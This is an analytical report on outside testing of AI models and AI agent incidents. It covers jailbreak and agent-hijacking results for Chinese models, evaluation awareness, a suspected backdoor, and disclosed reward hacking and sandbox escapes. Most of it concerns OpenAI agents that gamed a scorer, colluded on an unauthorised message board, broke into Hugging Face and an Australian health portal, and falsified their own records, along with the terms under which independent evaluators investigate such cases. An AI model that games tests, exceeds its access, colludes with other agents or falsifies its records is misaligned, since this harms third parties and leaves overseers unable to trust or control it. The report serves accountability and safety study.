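An earlier round of tests, on three older DeepSeek models, dealt more directly with safety. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the results in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

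These warnings are useful to anyone thinking of using the model, but US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". A Chinese developer could easily dismiss the findings as advertising. However, CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust its testers. In 2025 they found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 they reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

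CAISI had also tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In late 2025, CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

### CAISI's access to American models

CAISI can learn more about American models because their developers cooperate. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in August 2024, and that CAISI has since renegotiated the terms to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

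According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test the companies' models before public release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that refusals don't hide dangerous abilities. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

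A government can obtain part of this for open-weight models without asking the developer. Once it has the weights, it can run them in a secure facility without the developer's filters and modify them as it likes, but it can't get them before the developer publishes them.

The Kimi K3 assessment depended on cooperation from Moonshot's competitors. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed US models before comparing them with Kimi K3. Without that access, refusals could have made the US models look less capable and Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier.

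A test by the Israeli company A Security shows how much such choices may matter. In November 2026 the company had several models look for flaws planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The task differed from those in the government tests, and safeguards on the commercial models may also have affected the results. A Security had moved DeepSeek to a fixed hosting provider after trouble with earlier runs through another one.

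### What outside tests miss

Even a well-run test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, published a study of this ability, known as evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, explains that the researchers used a test Anthropic first developed, which puts models in fictional situations where something threatens their goals or continued operation. In a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the same level as American models.

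The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so it offers little reassurance about later models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%. Anthropic has a testing agreement with the US government, so a developer's cooperation doesn't eliminate the problem.

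A model can also recognise a test without behaving better because of it. The Next Web treats the scores as measuring both, but Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, told Chow more cautiously that test results "might not reflect" how a model behaves once people are using it.

The problem affects some findings more than others. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone in a fictional office may still blackmail someone in a real one. But a model that completes a simulated network attack has shown that it can, whether or not it thought the attack was real. Kimi K3's one full success and its failure to refuse are therefore fairly solid findings. Its low scores are less solid because a model could deliberately underperform, though there is no evidence that Kimi K3 did.

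Evaluators can also miss behaviour simply because it is rare. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a possible example. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, the research group Cohere Labs found that the model sometimes tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server, even when someone else was running it offline. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, so an evaluator who ran 10,000 tasks would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

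Other companies reproduced Cohere's findings and thought an accident in training was more likely than a deliberate backdoor, but none could rule a backdoor out. Alibaba might be able to settle the matter by examining how it trained the model. Similarly, test scores may suggest that a Chinese developer distilled an American model but can't prove it, while the developer might be able to settle the question by examining its own training process.

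Testing a finished model also reveals little about what its developer will do next. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few months after Kimi K3, scored 81% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, up from its predecessor's 33%. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the July assessment. An outside tester is also unlikely to learn of accidents inside the company, such as an agent escaping its test environment and attacking someone else's computers, unless the developer or the victim discloses them.

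### What Chinese developers disclose

Chinese developers do disclose some of their accidents. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found several accounts of reward hacking in the technical papers they published in 2026. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed its systems during training. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek described agents using network connections to look for answers outside the test.

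DeepSeek was the most forthcoming. Its model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company had blocked other routes to it. Alibaba compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment, but Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba did not measure how often such attempts succeeded.

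None of the papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organisation, and no outside evaluator has produced evidence that either has happened. But the papers are a poor guide to how often incidents occur, because each company decides what to include. Moonshot's paper did not mention any tendency of Kimi K3 to look for answers outside its test environment, but when the American company Frontier Security tested it in an environment that mistakenly allowed access to certain websites, Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub.

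Chinese law probably adds to the secrecy. Since 2025 companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American law doesn't generally require public disclosure either. Z.ai used to publish a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said were already publicly known. It later took the list down and said that future findings would go through state databases. A foreign government in contact only with Z.ai might therefore learn less than one that was also in contact with the Chinese authorities.

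The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, tests Chinese models with help from an industry alliance. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful output three times as often under attacks meant to provoke it. Most of the reported results are anonymous, which protects the participating companies but leaves customers and foreign evaluators unable to tell which models to avoid.

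For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests are not a legal requirement of the kind that would reassure a foreign government. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese AI law specialist whom ChinAI cites, says that Chinese rules for the most capable models don't require regular attempts to break the models' safeguards, and that the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

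### Effects on releases and safeguards

There is little sign that the Kimi K3 assessment changed what Moonshot did with the model. Four days was not long to reconsider a release, but Moonshot announced no delay or new safeguards. It may have found the results encouraging, since they put Kimi K3 well behind models that American companies were already selling.

Moonshot was more careful with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and said it did not want its open-weight models to extend the frontier of cyber capability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released version scored 81.0% on the company's internal benchmark, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%. Nobody has independently verified these figures. Moonshot has not publicly linked the change to the British and American tests,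 and it had other reasons to be careful. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

Despite the precautions, Colville reports, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model the highest cyber score of any open-weight model and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds. So the more serious criticism in the July assessment, that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent attacks, seems to apply to its successor as well. Moonshot published the weights anyway on 5 November, arguing that defenders should have access to such tools too.

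DeepSeek's record is no more encouraging. It released V4 Pro nearly seven months after NIST published the jailbreak results for the company's older models, yet "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training, still worked on it in Neo Research's tests. Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max both resisted the same prompt, so at least some Chinese developers could clearly defend against it. A DeepSeek researcher said at a conference in November 2026 that the company was looking into restricting some of its models' abilities, but he did not attribute this to foreign tests.

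The US government has had more influence over developers it deals with directly. OpenAI, for example, limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But OpenAI is also subject to American law and Moonshot is not, so contact alone doesn't explain the difference. CAISI could presumably have shown Moonshot its results in private, but it couldn't have made the company wait.

Outside tests may help a model's users more than they improve its safeguards. CNAS, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Kimi K3's assessment would have been due by 19 July, eight days before the deadline for releasing the weights. Companies could have used that time to decide whether to adopt the model, or to strengthen their defences against it.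 But the institutes completed only two tests in seven days, and a three-day limit would leave even less time to look for rare or disguised behaviour.

The tests have also had little effect on American policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still talk as though China were about to win. When she asked how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

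## OpenAI, its outside investigators and the Australian government

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, and in July a much larger group of agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' records within weeks of the July break-in, but it took 12 weeks to tell Australia about the June incident.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

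The agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The company publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. Eight days later it agreed to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was on contract to METR. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August 2026. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

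The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Until the third visit, the investigators had mistaken "PHASEONE", the name of an agent, for a stage in the agents' plan.

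OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

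Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The designers of the test estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers anyway, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included such a check.

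Agents falsified the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more skilful ones.

### The terms of METR's access

OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could study, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in a short summary of the report. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. These dates excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

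The agreement also limited the investigators to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable, but it also gave the company a chance to share the blame.

Just before the investigation began, METR published a proposal for how such inquiries should work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted inquiries to establish what motives lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training had produced them. Its agreement with OpenAI let it study the motives but not their origins in training. The agreement also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other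 circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

The investigators could not run experiments on the main model either. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it. METR could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search them.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In return, METR could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text acknowledging it. METR said OpenAI had not. The right to say this gave METR some leverage, because reporting that OpenAI had hidden something important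 would have embarrassed the company.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had influenced some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its conclusions.

Some readers thought the arrangement was far too generous to OpenAI. On the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to let METR investigate again. The commenter wanted access and editorial freedom like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. This criticism seems too sweeping, since METR published much that was unflattering to OpenAI. But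 METR's access depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and a company with more to hide could have offered worse terms or none.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents were often biased toward the agents they were reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR did not catch its analysis agents lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed if they had.

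METR had stronger evidence that it had the right records. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

### What the outsiders added

OpenAI (2026) published its own technical report on the same day as METR's. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' is 91. Redwood Research (2026) published the joint report on its own site under the same title, so that copy is not a second opinion on METR's findings.

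OpenAI itself disclosed some of the most damaging facts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company admitted it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. It also said the agents had entered other organisations' systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in. OpenAI had already revealed the message board at a security conference on 5 August.

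These admissions make it harder to argue that OpenAI used its outside investigators to hide its failures. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of most of what happened before 7 July.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass the test. In its clearest correction, METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to understand the scorer. A company that believed Fortune's explanation might concentrate on protecting its answer keys, but METR's findings suggest that it should also remove impossible tasks from its tests.

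The outside investigators also studied in great detail how the agents cooperated and tried to falsify records. The two inquiries overlapped, so it is hard to tell exactly how much of this OpenAI would have found or published on its own. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that METR and Redwood's assessment would inform its technical report.

### The Medicare notification

The Australian incident was smaller. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

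OpenAI discovered the incident while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, according to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The timeline draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released on 23 November.

OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI explained what the agent had done and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

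The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, but rated the impact "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until 19 September. By then, the minister's staff were worried that OpenAI might announce it first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email.

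OpenAI could have given notice much sooner. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI already knew about the incident, though it isn't clear whether Altman did. Despite having direct access to one of the most senior people in the Australian government, the company reported the breach through a public inbox.

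### The October hearing and Australia's response

Albanese told Altman of his "extreme concern", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). OpenAI then apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on 29 September.

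A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to know more before speaking to those affected, and that it had since learned to give notice even with partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

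At the hearing, OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents.

Kwon promised OpenAI would in future notify affected organisations immediately and keep them informed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would monitor new models more closely during training. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report such incidents. They also conceded that reporting was currently voluntary, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident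 spojený s OpenAI*.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered in September. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report misbehaving models immediately and open their models to evaluation. But the recommendation on reporting only tells the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

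The government published these recommendations but not the review's findings. The public therefore knows far more about how the agents behaved at Hugging Face, where OpenAI controlled what outsiders could publish, than in the Medicare portal.

### Why OpenAI was more open about Hugging Face

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by 12 August |
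| First public statement of OpenAI's role | OpenAI, 21 July | Australian government, 24 September |
| Help for outsiders | About 1,300 transcripts and six days on site | Briefings and an offer of supporting evidence |
| Detailed public findings | 91-page report | Review findings withheld |

Most of the delay in Australia happened because OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. Up to 55 of the 84 days between the intrusion and the email passed before the company found out. Not finding out sooner was a serious failure, since OpenAI had the relevant records all along, but it can't have been a decision to keep quiet.

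The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse. Kwon's explanation was that OpenAI wanted more facts, but the company had brought METR in while it was still investigating the Hugging Face attack, and its understanding changed during METR's visits, so it was evidently able to share an unfinished investigation. OpenAI may have had too many incidents to deal with at once, given how many organisations it eventually notified, but that would not explain why it used a public inbox.

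Publicity probably explains much of the difference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already cut off the intruders when OpenAI contacted it about the credentials the intruders had used. Hugging Face then published a technical account in July. OpenAI could no longer keep the attack secret, and inviting respected outsiders to examine it would make the company's version more believable. In Australia, nobody else appeared to know that anything had happened, so OpenAI had little to gain from moving quickly.

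However, a company concerned only with publicity might never have told Australia. OpenAI reported an intrusion that the government might not have discovered, as well as incidents at many other organisations. Goodwill may have played a part, and so may self-interest. After the Hugging Face affair, having a journalist or former employee reveal a concealed breach would have been far more damaging to OpenAI than disclosing it.

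OpenAI let METR in voluntarily, so a legal duty can't explain why METR got so much access. But Australia had no such duty, which allowed OpenAI to wait. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law. The police said they weren't investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty for the breach or the delay.

OpenAI also had more control over METR than over a government. It could choose the questions and dates and remove sensitive material before publication, whereas Australia could hold hearings, pass laws and embarrass the company at any time. This difference could plausibly explain why OpenAI was more open with METR, but two incidents aren't enough to separate the effect of control from that of publicity. Publication rights became a central issue in later contracts for evaluators working inside AI companies.

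Australia's planned reporting duty would address only part of the problem. If the law had required OpenAI to report within three days of discovering the breach, for example, Services Australia would have heard about it by about 15 August instead of 10 September. But the portal would still have been vulnerable for eight weeks before that, when OpenAI had evidence of the intrusion but had not looked at it. To shorten that period, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents. One of six obligations the government is considering comes close to this, because it would make companies maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and use, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

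The design of the penalties will matter too. Piper Alderman raised the question of whether the government could use companies' reports against them. According to HeadTopics, companies that come forward in time should get some protection. Without that protection, a developer that finds an old intrusion nobody else knows about would have a good reason to say nothing. But if the protection is too strong, a developer could leave its agents unmonitored and escape punishment by coming forward promptly.

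## Negotiating the terms for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in. An embedded evaluator stays much longer and can look for problems before they cause an incident. Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies host such evaluators, and Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do so. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Amodei wanted outside teams to have "employee-like access" and to check whether companies were keeping their safety commitments.

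Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. By the end of November, METR had most of these terms at Anthropic, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four evaluators.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators tried to settle the terms before the companies did. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026, sets out five conditions. By October it had more than 200 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories had an interest in the terms. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity, and all three organisations now evaluate Anthropic or OpenAI.

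**Independence.** An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, give it other significant business, or make any payment depend on what the evaluator finds. Otherwise an evaluator might tone down a report to protect a consulting contract. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, fits this condition poorly. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic is itself paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

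Companies should embed **several evaluators** from different organisations, with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with company staff. This makes it harder for a company to rely on one lenient evaluator, and a biologist may notice what a software specialist misses. But Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, so either could still pick several lenient ones. Anthropic's framework for AI legislation proposes to address this with a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework would also require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and Faculty would probably not qualify.

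**Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, terms of work and what they had access to. Otherwise, a reader might take a clean report on one training run as a verdict on the whole company. Evaluators should also be able to take findings directly to the board, so that managers can't keep bad ones from the directors. The signatories would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They would also put a time limit on the redaction process, so that a company couldn't hold up a report until the model was obsolete.

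**Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator should be able to publish something unflattering without fear of being sued or losing its funding. This condition protects evaluators but not the company employees who talk to them, an omission that soon became important at OpenAI.

Evaluators should have access to the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who assess comparable risks, and should be able to speak to staff one to one. If the company selects the evidence, evaluators can miss what it leaves out, even if it didn't mean to hide anything. METR ran into this problem early in its Hugging Face investigation.

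### What the companies asked for in October

The companies' first demands differed greatly from these conditions. Reuters reported in October, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. The precautions under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

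Both precautions would protect secrets but make the evaluations worse. An employee is unlikely to criticise a manager while a colleague listens, and an observer would learn which leads the evaluators were following. A ban on working for rivals would make it harder to compare companies, and an evaluator with access to only one company would have more to lose by offending it. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any ban evidently doesn't cover the whole organisation, though it could cover individual researchers.

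Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

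OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters had also seen an existing contract between an AI company and an evaluator that could bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much an evaluator can publish under such a clause depends largely on what the company calls confidential.

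### Why trade secrets and evidence of risk overlap

To judge whether training has taught a model to deceive people, an evaluator needs to know what behaviour the training rewarded and what data it used. A competitor could use the same details to build a better model, so even a company acting in good faith will sometimes want to remove the evidence that would let readers check a conclusion.

The overlap is especially large on the question of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If a company's models are doing much of the work on their successors, development may move too fast for people to supervise, and competitors would also be keen to know how well that work is going. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines what Anthropic wrote on this subject in its February risk report. Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal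 tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models. The report only summarised the results.

Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that report, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence. A rule that lets evaluators challenge redactions is of little use here, because a company can leave evidence out of the document instead of redacting it. The Forum's conditions deal with this better, since they would let evaluators publish evidence as well as conclusions.

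Security is another reason for secrecy, and sometimes a better one. A detailed account of a gap in a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or an AI agent trying to avoid detection, until the company closes the gap. Attackers can also target the evaluators. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believed they had reached no sensitive information, but a break-in would become more valuable to attackers as evaluators gained more access.

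### The dismissals at OpenAI

During these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

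Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The two accounts may describe the same conduct. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator too much, which OpenAI could call mishandling information and the employee could call cooperation. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

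The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. If that fear is widespread, OpenAI's evaluators will have trouble learning anything that isn't in the files. Employees tell evaluators where to look, and without that help, even an evaluator with excellent access to documents may never open the right one.

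Balesni also said that in his last week at the company, outside assessors were bargaining over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised them access like an employee's. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, and nobody had a good answer.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Excluding the architecture could matter for safety, for example if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read.

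Anthropic can't veto what METR says about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Balesni described a very different mood at OpenAI.

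METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

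Requiring evaluators to earn trust before they see a company's secrets makes some sense. But the tiers also give new evaluators a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic reads their work before deciding whether to promote them. A lowest-tier evaluator that reached a harsh conclusion would need Anthropic's permission to publish it, and might lose its chance of better access if it insisted on publishing.

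### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce are research organisations that assess AI models for safety risks, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. The table compares the terms at OpenAI with those of METR and SecureBio at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
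|---|---|---|---|
| METR (Anthropic) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of internal risk assessment teams | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio (Anthropic) | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo (OpenAI) | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; approved staff contacts | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain |
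| METR (OpenAI) | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce (OpenAI) | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire (OpenAI) | Monitoring and debugging of training | "Deep access", not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

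Apollo, whose assignment is the most carefully described, will test whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from what it publishes but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable.

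Anything Apollo learns in conversation is harder to use. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that an embedded evaluator is well placed to collect.

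Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

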